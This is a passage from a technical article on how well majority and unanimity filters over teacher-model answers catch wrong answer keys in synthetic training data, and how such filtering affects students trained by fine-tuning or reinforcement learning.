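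*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) turns this dependence into a rule. Suppose that the most common wrong answer to a problem never gets more than $1/L$ of the total probability of all wrong answers. Then any answer with a probability above $1/L$ must be correct. In the variant with the 80% wrong answer, $L$ is $0.98/0.80$, or 1.225, so an answer must be correct if the teacher gives it more than about 82% of the time. In the original pool, a misleading problem has only one wrong answer, so $L$ is 1, the threshold is 100%, and even unanimous agreement doesn't prove an answer correct. A developer needs problems with known answers to estimate $L$, and has to assume that the new problems resemble them.

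In the original pool, wrong answers to hard problems never match, which favors the filter. If the wrong half of the samples on each hard problem all gave the same answer, reliability at $k=2$ would be 74.5% instead of 80.7%. Reasoning models may be closer to this case than older ones. Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that two wrong answers from the same model match more often when its reasoning mode is on. Brodley and Friedl's error formulas for their filters also leave out such matches, because the formulas assume that the classifiers err independently.

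### A majority filter on the same pool

Now suppose the developer keeps a problem when more than half of the samples agree. With more than two samples, this rule is better than unanimity on both counts in the original pool:

| Samples ($k$) | Unanimity: yield | Unanimity: reliability | Majority: yield | Majority: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.3% | 78.5% | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| 8 | 52.7% | 75.8% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
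| 16 | 37.3% | 70.9% | 85.0% | 82.4% |

The majority filter allows an occasional wrong answer, so at $k=16$ it keeps nearly all the easy problems and about 100 of the hard ones. It also keeps nearly all 150 misleading problems, so its reliability barely improves with more samples.

Taking the most common of sixteen answers and discarding nothing would do better still, with 85% of all 1,000 answers correct. On hard problems the correct answer is almost always the most common, since every wrong answer appears only once. This advantage would shrink if the wrong answers on hard problems were often the same.

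Unanimity gives higher reliability than a majority requirement when the shared mistakes are less stable. In the variant with the 80% wrong answer, sixteen unanimous samples give 98.4% reliability, while a majority of sixteen gives only 82.5%, because a majority requirement can't remove an answer that the teacher gives 80% of the time. However, the developer keeps only 27% of the problems with unanimity, compared with 85% with a majority.

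Majority votes can also become less accurate with more samples. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy rose and then fell as they drew more answers from GPT-3.5 on MMLU physics questions. They attribute this to a mix of questions that the model usually gets right and questions that it usually gets wrong. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 80% of the time on 60% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A single answer is correct 64% of the time. Accuracy peaks at 69.6% with seven votes. With an unlimited number of votes it falls to 60%, because the vote is then always right on the first group and always wrong on the second. Accuracy rises before it falls because the vote settles sooner on the first group, where the model is further from an even split.

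*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured the two groups separately, with GPT-OSS-120B judging whether coding agents' work met written criteria. On the criteria that the model usually judged correctly, accuracy with seven votes was 99.6%. On the 19.8% of criteria that it usually misjudged, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven. With nine votes it was necessarily zero, because those nine runs had determined which criteria belonged to the group.

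### What happens to the hard problems

The reliability figures do not show how sharply unanimity reduces the share of hard problems. Hard problems make up 25% of the original pool, 8.4% of the problems kept when two samples must agree, and 2.4% when four must agree. At $k=4$, an easy problem is 13 times as likely to pass as a hard one. At $k=16$, the developer would need about 260 such pools to expect one hard problem to pass.

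Losing hard problems beyond the second sample does not improve accuracy. Every hard problem that passes at $k=2$ already has the correct answer, so removing any of them with a stricter filter makes the dataset easier and less reliable. A majority filter keeps more hard problems, which still make up 9.5% of the retained data at $k=4$ and 11.8% at $k=16$.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses the term "unanimity attrition" for the fall in yield as more judges have to agree. If $K$ independent judges each make a yes-or-no judgment and err with probability $\varepsilon$, they all agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^K + \varepsilon^K$. With a 10% error rate, three judges agree 73% of the time and five agree 59% of the time. The five-judge filter therefore discards about two items in five, even though the errors are random and no particular item is confusing.

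In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) generated 150,000 mathematics problems and had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solve each one three times. All three answers matched on about 45,000 problems (30%), and at least two matched on about 90,000 (60%). If $A_k$ is the yield of a unanimity filter with $k$ samples, the chance that at least two of three answers match is $3A_2 - 2A_3$, so these figures imply that two samples would have agreed on about 40% of the problems. If the teacher had one repeatable answer to each problem and gave it with the same probability on every problem, a yield of 40% at $k=2$ would mean only 25% at $k=3$. The observed 30% suggests a mixture of problems with very stable answers and problems with scattered ones, as in the invented pool.

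Most generated problems have no difficulty label, so it is hard to see directly which ones a filter discards. Seegmiller and colleagues got around this with a related filter that asks a model whether a problem is solvable, without comparing any answers. They suspected that it was rejecting good problems, so they ran it on MATH-500, whose problems are human-written and have known answers. Nearly every rejection there must be a mistake. The filter kept these shares:

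| Difficulty level | Problems | Kept as solvable | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 37 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 105 | 81 | 77.1% |
| 4 | 128 | 88 | 68.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 68 | 50.7% |
| All | 500 | 349 | 69.8% |

The model rejected 30% of the genuine problems overall and half of those at the hardest level. It seems to have misclassified problems it had trouble solving as having no answer. Level 5 fell from 26.8% of the problems to 19.5%, a milder bias than in the invented pool. But a developer who first asks a model about solvability and then requires unanimous answers applies both biases against the hardest problems.

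## How often agreed answers are wrong in practice

How reliable a unanimity filter is depends on how often the teacher gives the same wrong answer on every sample. The measured share of agreed answers that are wrong ranges from almost none in a product-labelling task to about half on graduate-level science questions. Most of these measurements used existing questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about generated training data.

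### Errors that repeat on every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined self-consistent errors by having a model answer each question once with greedy decoding and 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a self-consistent error if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning. They called any other wrong greedy answer an inconsistent error.

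In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger teacher therefore makes fewer mistakes overall, but requiring unanimous answers catches a smaller share of them. The models date from 2024 and the questions were short and factual. Results could differ on long calculations, where more of the errors are slips that vary between samples.

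Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting errors. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a method that measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones. It can score below 0.5 because self-consistent errors by definition show no variation, while some correct answers vary and so look less certain. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations did better, but its score also fell, from 0.92 on inconsistent errors to 0.79 on self-consistent ones.

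### Hard multiple-choice questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer-science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, sampling 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, the full-size gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Without any filter, its most common answer was wrong in 52% of cases. Requiring 80% agreement therefore discarded nearly a quarter of the cases and lowered the error rate by only four percentage points.

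This error rate is probably too high an estimate for a current pipeline. The model dates from April 2025, the questions were very hard for it, and the participants asked it to answer without reasoning step by step. When they prompted the smaller gpt-4.1-mini to reason first, the error rate among its agreed answers fell from 39% to 28%. Some GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version, but Ding got nearly the same agreement and accuracy in a smaller rerun with a recorded version.

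Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 of the questions in two different ways. The most common choice had the same content in every order for only 56% of these questions with gpt-4.1 and 35% with gpt-4.1-mini. Accuracy fell from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1 and from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini, though 48 questions are too few for precise estimates. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, regardless of where the correct answer was. When a teacher solves a generated multiple-choice question several times with the options in a fixed order, its answers may match partly because of such position biases. Shuffling the options between samples removes this source of agreement with almost no extra work.

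Even recent models give many wrong answers that stay the same when the options are shuffled. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* tested six language models on 1,700 graduate-level and legal exam questions, each with its options in eight different orders. Depending on the model, 17.8% to 21.5% of the answers that stayed the same in all eight orders were wrong. The models scored between about 56% and 72% on a single presentation, so keeping only unanimous answers lowered the error rate, but it left as few as 35% of the questions. The researchers requested low reasoning effort, and the models might have done better with more.

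Small models' answers can often be wrong even when they agree. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and only 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, where guessing would give 25%. Llama-3-8B was more accurate on the questions where its answers agreed least.

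Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a stable preference for one wrong answer can by itself explain agreement on wrong answers. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often the model gave each wrong answer. They then simulated independent samples with those probabilities and compared the result with a held-out run. In five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on wrong answers. With Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Allowing the preferences to vary between runs could account for the rest.

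These results fit the earlier arithmetic on unanimity, which treated samples as independent draws with fixed probabilities for each question.

### What reasoning changes

Ding's main experiments did not include models trained to reason at length, which are now the usual teachers. Althoubi tested the effect of reasoning with Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be on or off with the same weights. Each model answered every question eight times. To measure how often wrong answers match, Althoubi used the collision index:

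$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers to a problem and $n_a$ is the number of times the wrong answer $a$ appears. The index is the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples are the same. Suppose a teacher attempts the pencil problem eight times and gets it wrong seven times, answering 66 four times, 46 twice and 18 once. The index is $(12 + 2 + 0)/42$, or one third. If all seven wrong answers were 66, the index would be 1.

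The table shows the average index for problems with at least two wrong answers. AMC is a high-school mathematics contest, and MMLU-Pro is a set of questions from many subjects, here with ten options each.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
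| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on than off in all ten comparisons. The two modes fail on different problems, which could have caused the difference, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong answers in each mode. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

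But reasoning also made errors much less common, reducing the average share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects work against each other in a unanimity filter, because fewer problems have mostly wrong answers but the wrong answers are more likely to match. Althoubi withdrew a count of problems on which every sample was wrong, because it depended too much on each mode's overall accuracy. The study therefore doesn't show whether reasoning increases or reduces the number of wrong answers that pass such a filter.

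The table also shows that the type of answer matters. Wrong answers matched far less often on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999, than on the multiple-choice tests. Among the multiple-choice tests, having more options made little difference. The measured index was nearly the same on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, although it would be about 0.33 on GPQA and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro if models chose evenly among the wrong options. When models make errors, they seem to choose mostly from a few tempting wrong options, however many others there are.

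Giving more weight to samples that the model seems confident about did not help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations improved significantly on a plain majority vote.

### Product labels, where agreement worked

Agreement was much more reliable in a product-labelling task. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a pipeline to generate 12,726 product descriptions. The pipeline paired each description with a claim about one attribute, such as "colour: silver", and labelled the claim correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the text. Seven models from different developers then judged every claim with three prompts, giving 21 judgments per claim.

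The majority judgment matched the pipeline's label for 11,310 products. An expert checked 400 of these and overturned 12 labels (3%). All 12 were cases in which some of the judgments differed, and none of the 100 unanimous cases was overturned. That doesn't mean unanimous labels are never wrong. If a check of $n$ random items finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

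For 100 items, this is about 3%.

The published totals allow a rough comparison with Ding's result for gpt-4.1. The sample of 400 had relatively few unanimous cases, so the estimated error rate for all accepted product labels is slightly lower, at 2.4%.

| | gpt-4.1 on GPQA, at least 80% agreement | Product labels, majority matches pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before filtering | 52% | 9.5% |
| Share of wrong answers that pass | 71% | 22% |
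| Share of correct answers that pass | 83% | 96% |
| Wrong after filtering | 48% | 2.4% |

The product labels started with far fewer errors than gpt-4.1's answers, and the filter was also much better at removing them. Both differences lowered the share of accepted labels that were wrong. If 52% of the product labels had been wrong and the pass rates had stayed the same, about 20% of the accepted labels would have been wrong. If only 9.5% of gpt-4.1's answers had been wrong, about 8% of the accepted answers would still have been wrong.

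Task difficulty is a better explanation for the difference than the number of possible answers, which was lower for the product task (three labels) than for GPQA (four options). Most of the product claims can be checked by reading a short text, and a model that misreads one is not especially likely to make the same mistake as the others. GPQA questions require expert knowledge, and their wrong options are meant to be plausible. The product labels also had a second source of evidence, because the pipeline had written each description to fit its label. This resembles the Answer-Consistency rule, which compares later solutions with the answer written alongside the problem.

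The study of option orders included two versions of Jev, a model that assigns probabilities directly to the options it receives, and tested both on harder and easier questions. On the main 1,700 questions, Jev's accuracy was about 50%, and 37% to 38% of its unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of MMLU-Pro questions, its accuracy was about 86%, and 8% to 9% of its unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement is therefore least reliable on the problems the teacher finds hardest, which are often the ones developers most want to add.

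### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model can catch a teacher's repeated errors only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

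Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different developers. This may be because strong models mostly miss questions with a very tempting wrong option. Faulty answer keys may also contribute, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will seem to share an error.

Ding's smaller comparison found the same pattern across developers. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with the 38% expected from their general letter preferences. For gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 6 of 12 (50%), which was not statistically significant.

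Models also share errors when they have no answer options to choose from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had three older models from different developers estimate the probabilities of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

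A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In the product-labelling study, the 21 judgments had a correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above $1/0.36$, or about 2.8. Using different models worked better than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

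#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A few questions were flawed. Some required a document the models didn't have, and one included an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

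In the study by Manrique and colleagues, majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about 10 points above their average. It lost to the top four partly because the weakest models, with accuracies below 60%, had equal votes. The paper concludes that majority voting does not help, but this applies to a developer who already knows which model is best.

Applied to the same answers, a filter that required all 15 models to agree would be at least 95% reliable. All the models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so even if they chose the same wrong option on each of those five, 95 of the 100 unanimous answers would be correct. But the filter would keep only about a third of the questions, and even the weakest model got all but at most five of those right.

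Tan and colleagues' results are also more encouraging about using a second model as a check. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. This is much lower than the 60% that Kim and colleagues found when they counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and they required it to repeat the same error on every sample. Their figure is closer to what happens in a filter. A second model can remove many of the teacher's repeated errors by answering those questions correctly, even if the two models often match when both are wrong.

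### Checks by programs and other models

A program can check an answer differently from another written solution. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) compared several such checks on 150 competition problems. Three open reasoning models each wrote 16 solutions per problem, and the most common answer was correct 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 solutions in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the existing answers could have produced the correct one.

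Ma and Zhang then generated eight more answers to each problem and replaced the majority answer if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. When the same model solved the problem again, the majority answer rarely changed, and it never changed if seven or more had to agree.

Programs did better. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and the researchers ran them. Requiring five matching outputs corrected 2.81 wrong answers per 100 cases and replaced 0.67 correct answers with wrong ones. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and introduced no new errors. The improvement is useful but small, since about 22 answers per 100 were wrong to begin with. Programs avoid arithmetic mistakes, but if the model has misunderstood the problem, its program will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

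Having a second model solve the problems helped most when it was stronger than the first. When five matching answers were required, a stronger second model corrected about 9 answers per 100 cases. But the two models together did no better than the stronger one alone, so a developer who has a better model should probably make it the teacher. The experiment tested replacing answers, but a filter can also discard a problem when two methods disagree. Discarding could remove more errors than replacement corrected, though it would also remove some sound problems.

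Errors can also be detected from the internal activations of a second model as it reads the teacher's answer. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on these activations and combined it with the classifier for the original model. This raised the detection score for self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. In a separate test of four candidates for the second model, a large one from a different family worked best. Training requires questions with known answers, and the method may work less well on new kinds of problem.

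Developers can also avoid the vote by having a program compute the stored answer when it creates the problem, though the answer can still be wrong if the program doesn't match the written problem. *VeRA* (2026) makes variants of competition problems this way. Experts checked 220 newly generated items and found no errors, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at 1.4% to 2.0%, depending on how similar the items were. But when the pipeline made problems harder, only 1,733 of 2,299 candidates passed the first check, and another 454 passed after repairs.

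### Audits of generated training data

Very few studies have directly audited training sets filtered by unanimity. The most useful audit would have experts solve a random sample of the generated problems that passed the filter and report how many stored answers were wrong. No such audit seems to exist for the large mathematics datasets that use unanimity. The product-labelling study comes close, but its labels came from many models and its task was much easier.

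When a model repeatedly writes problems and trains on its own majority answers, those answers can become less accurate. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that their estimated accuracy fell from 79% to 63% in the R-Zero system and from 72% to 61% in VisPlay. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority answers fell to 35% by the fifth round, which the paper attributes to increasingly difficult problems. These systems accept majority answers, so requiring unanimity would probably have removed some of the errors.

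Ill-posed problems contribute to the decline. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to check samples of R-Zero's problems and found that the share of invalid ones grew from round to round. R-Zero keeps only problems with agreement between 30% and 80%. By the fifth round, only 27.6% of the problems it kept were valid, a lower share than before filtering. A likely reason is that the upper limit removes sound problems that the model solves consistently, while ill-posed problems often produce divided answers and stay in the dataset. Developers who discard problems with unanimous answers as too easy also risk lowering the share of valid problems.

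The accuracy of agreed answers does not always fall. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled problems from an existing pool over three rounds of training. The share of problems on which the model's answers were identical and the accuracy of the labels both rose, even as the selected problems became harder. The models in R-Zero and *AERO* also wrote the problems, and could produce ones that were beyond their ability or had no answer.

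## Whether agreement filtering produces a better student

Even when a filter makes the stored answers more accurate, the student may not improve. In most experiments with supervised fine-tuning, removing doubtful or wrong answers made little difference. In one set of experiments with reinforcement learning, agreement filters raised the student's average score by two to four points. The experiments also used different teachers, problems and filters, so the training method is only one possible explanation for the difference in results.

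### Fine-tuning on filtered answers

For the OpenThoughts comparison, Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers in each field, sixteen per question. They then applied one filter at a time and trained the student on 31,600 of the answers that passed. For the majority filter, GPT-4o-mini picked the answers that agreed with the most common one. For programming questions, it judged from the code alone whether two programs did the same thing. The table shows the student's average over the eight benchmarks.

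| Answers used for training | Number | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Majority filter | 31,600 | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 31,600 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |

No filter in any field beat training on all the answers by more than 0.1 points, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final pipeline. But the student trained on all the answers had twice as much data, so a student trained on a random half of them is a fairer comparison. The majority filter scored 1.5 points higher than the random half in programming, but 0.6 lower in mathematics and 0.8 lower in science.

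The gain in programming may be partly luck. Seven of the eight filters beat the random half, including one that kept the shortest answers and one that kept the longest. Length can't explain both results, so the student trained on the random half probably scored unusually low. The losses in the other two fields are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, however, the student trained on majority answers to mathematics questions scored 62.3, compared with 64.8 for the random half.

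This filter removed individual answers, so a question with a divided vote stayed in the pool with fewer answers. The data therefore still shifted towards easy questions. If all sixteen answers to one question agree and only six agree on another, the first appears nearly three times as often in the filtered pool.

Other ways of checking answers gave mixed results too. Guha and colleagues trained one student on 16,000 programming examples after removing Python solutions that failed a test written by GPT-4o-mini, and another on 16,000 random examples. The first scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and the second scored 38.5. With an earlier dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, the effect of verifying the answers differed with the student's size. Verification lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's average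 from 62.1 to 64.5.

A strict checker can also discard too much. When Guha and colleagues checked the mathematics answers in OpenThoughts-114K with the Math-Verify program instead of a language model, the dataset shrank from 114,000 examples to 83,000, and the student's MATH-500 score fell from 89.0 to 82.2. The student trained on the smaller dataset scored only 55.0 when they graded its test answers with a different program, so the choice of grading program can affect the score more than the choice of filter.

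#### Removing answers known to be wrong

An agreement filter can only estimate which answers are wrong, but Yang, Wang and colleagues removed GPT-5.1 solutions whose final answers were actually incorrect. This removed about 22% of the solutions for MATH and 11% for AQUA, a multiple-choice mathematics dataset. On MATH, the Llama student's score barely changed, from 48.76% to 48.84%, and the Qwen student's rose from 59.72% to 60.42%. On AQUA, both scores fell, from 67.52% to 65.75% for Llama and from 74.76% to 74.25% for Qwen.

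None of these differences is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The filtered students also had less data and so fewer training steps, which may have hidden a small benefit. Still, removing nearly all the wrong final answers changed so little that an agreement filter can't be expected to do much better on the same questions. It might help more with newly generated problems, because it can remove ill-posed ones, which are less common in human-written datasets.

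Earlier results were similar. Toshniwal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on data with up to 20% bad solutions did little harm, and Huang, Liu and colleagues got their best students with a very lenient voting threshold.

One reason may be that a solution's usefulness to a student depends on more than its correctness. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 teachers for small students learning GSM8K and MATH. It scored each teacher from the student's gradients, which are the changes each example would make to the student's parameters. A teacher gets a poor score if its examples pull the student strongly in directions that few of its other examples share. The score doesn't require checking any answers, yet it predicted the students' results better than the teachers' accuracy did. Choosing a teacher by this score improved the student's performance by up to 7.4%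 over choosing the most accurate teacher.

Some kinds of bad text do harm fine-tuning, though. Panigrahi and colleagues used an untrained student as its own teacher. By one measure, its outputs were more varied than any other teacher's, but the student trained on them reached only 4% accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning on filtered problems

The clearest gains come from CoT-Self-Instruct, in which the teacher reasons as it writes new problems. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the teacher and trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an earlier stage of the same model, by reinforcement learning. Before training, the student's average score across MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and AMC 2023 was 36.1.

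The experiment compared a majority filter with a threshold of one half, Answer-Consistency, and RIP, which uses a reward model's scores instead of matching answers. The last column shows the results when every dataset had 893 problems.

| Filter | Problems kept | Average | Average with 893 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| Majority | 4,034 | 55.1 | 52.7 or 53.1 |
| RIP | 2,419 | 56.2 | 52.7 or 53.1 |
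| Answer-Consistency | 2,926 | 57.2 | 54.2 |

(Two tables in the paper swap the scores of the majority filter and RIP at the smaller size.)

All three filters improved the student, both when they reduced the amount of data and when every dataset was the same size. Training on 10,000 problems that passed Answer-Consistency raised the average score to 58.7. RIP did better than the majority filter on the full pool, so matching answers are not the only useful sign of a good problem.

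The averages make the gains look somewhat more certain than they are. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems but counts for a quarter of each average. Answer-Consistency raised the AMC score by 10.1 points, or about four problems, which was nearly 60% of its total gain. It raised the scores on the two largest benchmarks, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, by 1.6 and 1.1 points. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues averaged sixteen attempts at each problem, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

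#### Better answers or better problems?

A majority vote can improve a dataset by replacing a single sampled answer with a more reliable one and by identifying problems to discard. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues ran enough variants to separate these two effects. In the table, the plain prompt has the teacher write a new problem directly, and the reasoning prompt has it reason first.

| Model that answered, and prompt for writing problems | One sampled answer, all problems | Majority answer, all problems | Majority answer, low-agreement problems removed |
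|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, plain | 49.5 | 49.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 53.4 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, plain | 42.1 | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, reasoning | 42.5 | 43.5 | 44.3 |

When Qwen3-4B answered the problems, using majority answers changed the student's average by only 0.2 points in either direction. Discarding the low-agreement problems then added 0.9 to 2.9 points. When the weaker Qwen3-4B-Base answered them, using majority answers added 0.4 to 1.0 points, and discarding the low-agreement problems added another 0.8 to 1.1.

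Most of the benefit therefore came from discarding problems, especially with the better solver. The discarded problems probably included many that were ill-posed and others on which even the majority answer was wrong. Some may have been sound problems that were too hard for the student to learn from. The experiment doesn't show how much removing each group helped.

#### Training with mostly wrong keys

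Another comparison gives a rough idea of how much wrong answer keys can hurt the student. In one version, the teacher wrote each problem and its answer without reasoning. In another, it wrote similar problems in the same way but reasoned before answering. With 5,000 problems each, the student averaged 42.7 with the first set and 49.5 with the second. Since the main difference was in the answers, less accurate keys probably account for most of the 6.8-point gap.

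The keys in the first set must have been very poor, because only 646 of the 5,000 matched the majority answer. The student still improved on its untrained average of 36.1, but it may not have learned much mathematics from them. More than half of the improvement came from GPQA Diamond, where the untrained model had scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give. Training may have mainly taught it to give an answer in the expected form. Its score on AIME, the hardest mathematics test of the four, fell from 10.6% to 9.8%.

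Training on only the 646 matching problems raised the average to 45.1 with 87% less data, but a student trained on 893 unfiltered problems with reasoned answers reached 49.1. The filtered student probably scored lower because the teacher could answer the 646 problems correctly without working them out, so most of them were easy. Their answer keys were probably more accurate, but the student had less to learn from the problems.

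### Why the experiments disagree

A wrong answer could do more harm as a grading key than as part of a solution the student imitates. A solution to the pencil problem that ends in 66 may still contain good steps for the student to copy, but a key of 66 contains no steps and would cause every correct attempt to be marked wrong.

If six of the student's eight attempts give the correct answer, 30, and two give 66, a key that wrongly lists 66 produces a mean reward of 0.25. The two wrong attempts then get an advantage of +0.75, and the six correct ones get −0.25. The correct key would reverse the direction of training for every attempt, giving the wrong ones −0.75 and the correct ones +0.25.

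This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not test it directly, because none of them trained the same student by both methods on the same filtered and unfiltered data. The teachers and questions also differed. Guha and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 and questions from sources they had already compared and selected. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter teacher and problems it had just written, so their filters probably had more errors to remove.

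The number of errors can matter a great deal in fine-tuning too. Amin and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on its own answers, most of which were wrong, and it improved only when they removed the wrong ones. Fine-tuning may therefore tolerate a minority of wrong answers from a strong teacher but not a majority from a weak one.

The loss of hard problems may also explain the disagreement. The solvability check used by Seegmiller and colleagues, for example, rejected half of the hardest MATH-500 problems, and the 646 easy problems suggest that such a loss can limit a student. But in the main experiments by Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, discarding low-agreement problems helped, so the benefit of removing bad problems must have outweighed any loss of good hard ones. Their majority filter discarded only about a fifth of the problems. A strict unanimity filter would usually discard far more,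 and the loss could then outweigh the benefit.

In the OpenThoughts comparison, part of the advantage of leaving the answers unfiltered came from having twice as much data. In CoT-Self-Instruct, the filters' advantage remained when every dataset had 893 problems, so dataset size doesn't explain it.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of requiring unanimity. SAND-Math comes closest in its method, because Manem and colleagues kept a problem only if two new answers matched, but they did not train a comparison student on problems whose answers disagreed. Their students' gains show that the finished dataset was useful. Those gains could have come from the teacher's solutions, the difficulty of the problems or the later filters.

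#### Scattered and concentrated errors

The share of wrong answer keys alone may be a poor guide to how much harm they do in reinforcement learning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 keys are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over all kinds of problem, a student that uses the right method still earns the reward about 90% of the time, so training will tend to favour that method.

Now suppose that all 100 errors are on problems in which someone gives items away, because the teacher always adds those items instead of subtracting them. If the dataset has no other problems of this kind, subtracting never earns a reward on them. A student that already makes this mistake sometimes will learn to add, even though 90% of the keys in the whole dataset are correct.

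A unanimity filter mostly removes scattered errors, so it can reduce the number of wrong answer keys while leaving those most likely to teach the student a consistent mistake.

### Rewarding a model for matching its own majority

In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model trains on questions that have no answer key. Its own majority answer serves as the key:

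1. The model samples many solutions to a question.
2. A program takes the most common final answer as the key.
3. Every solution that reaches this answer earns a reward of one, and the others earn zero.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the updated model starts again at the first step.

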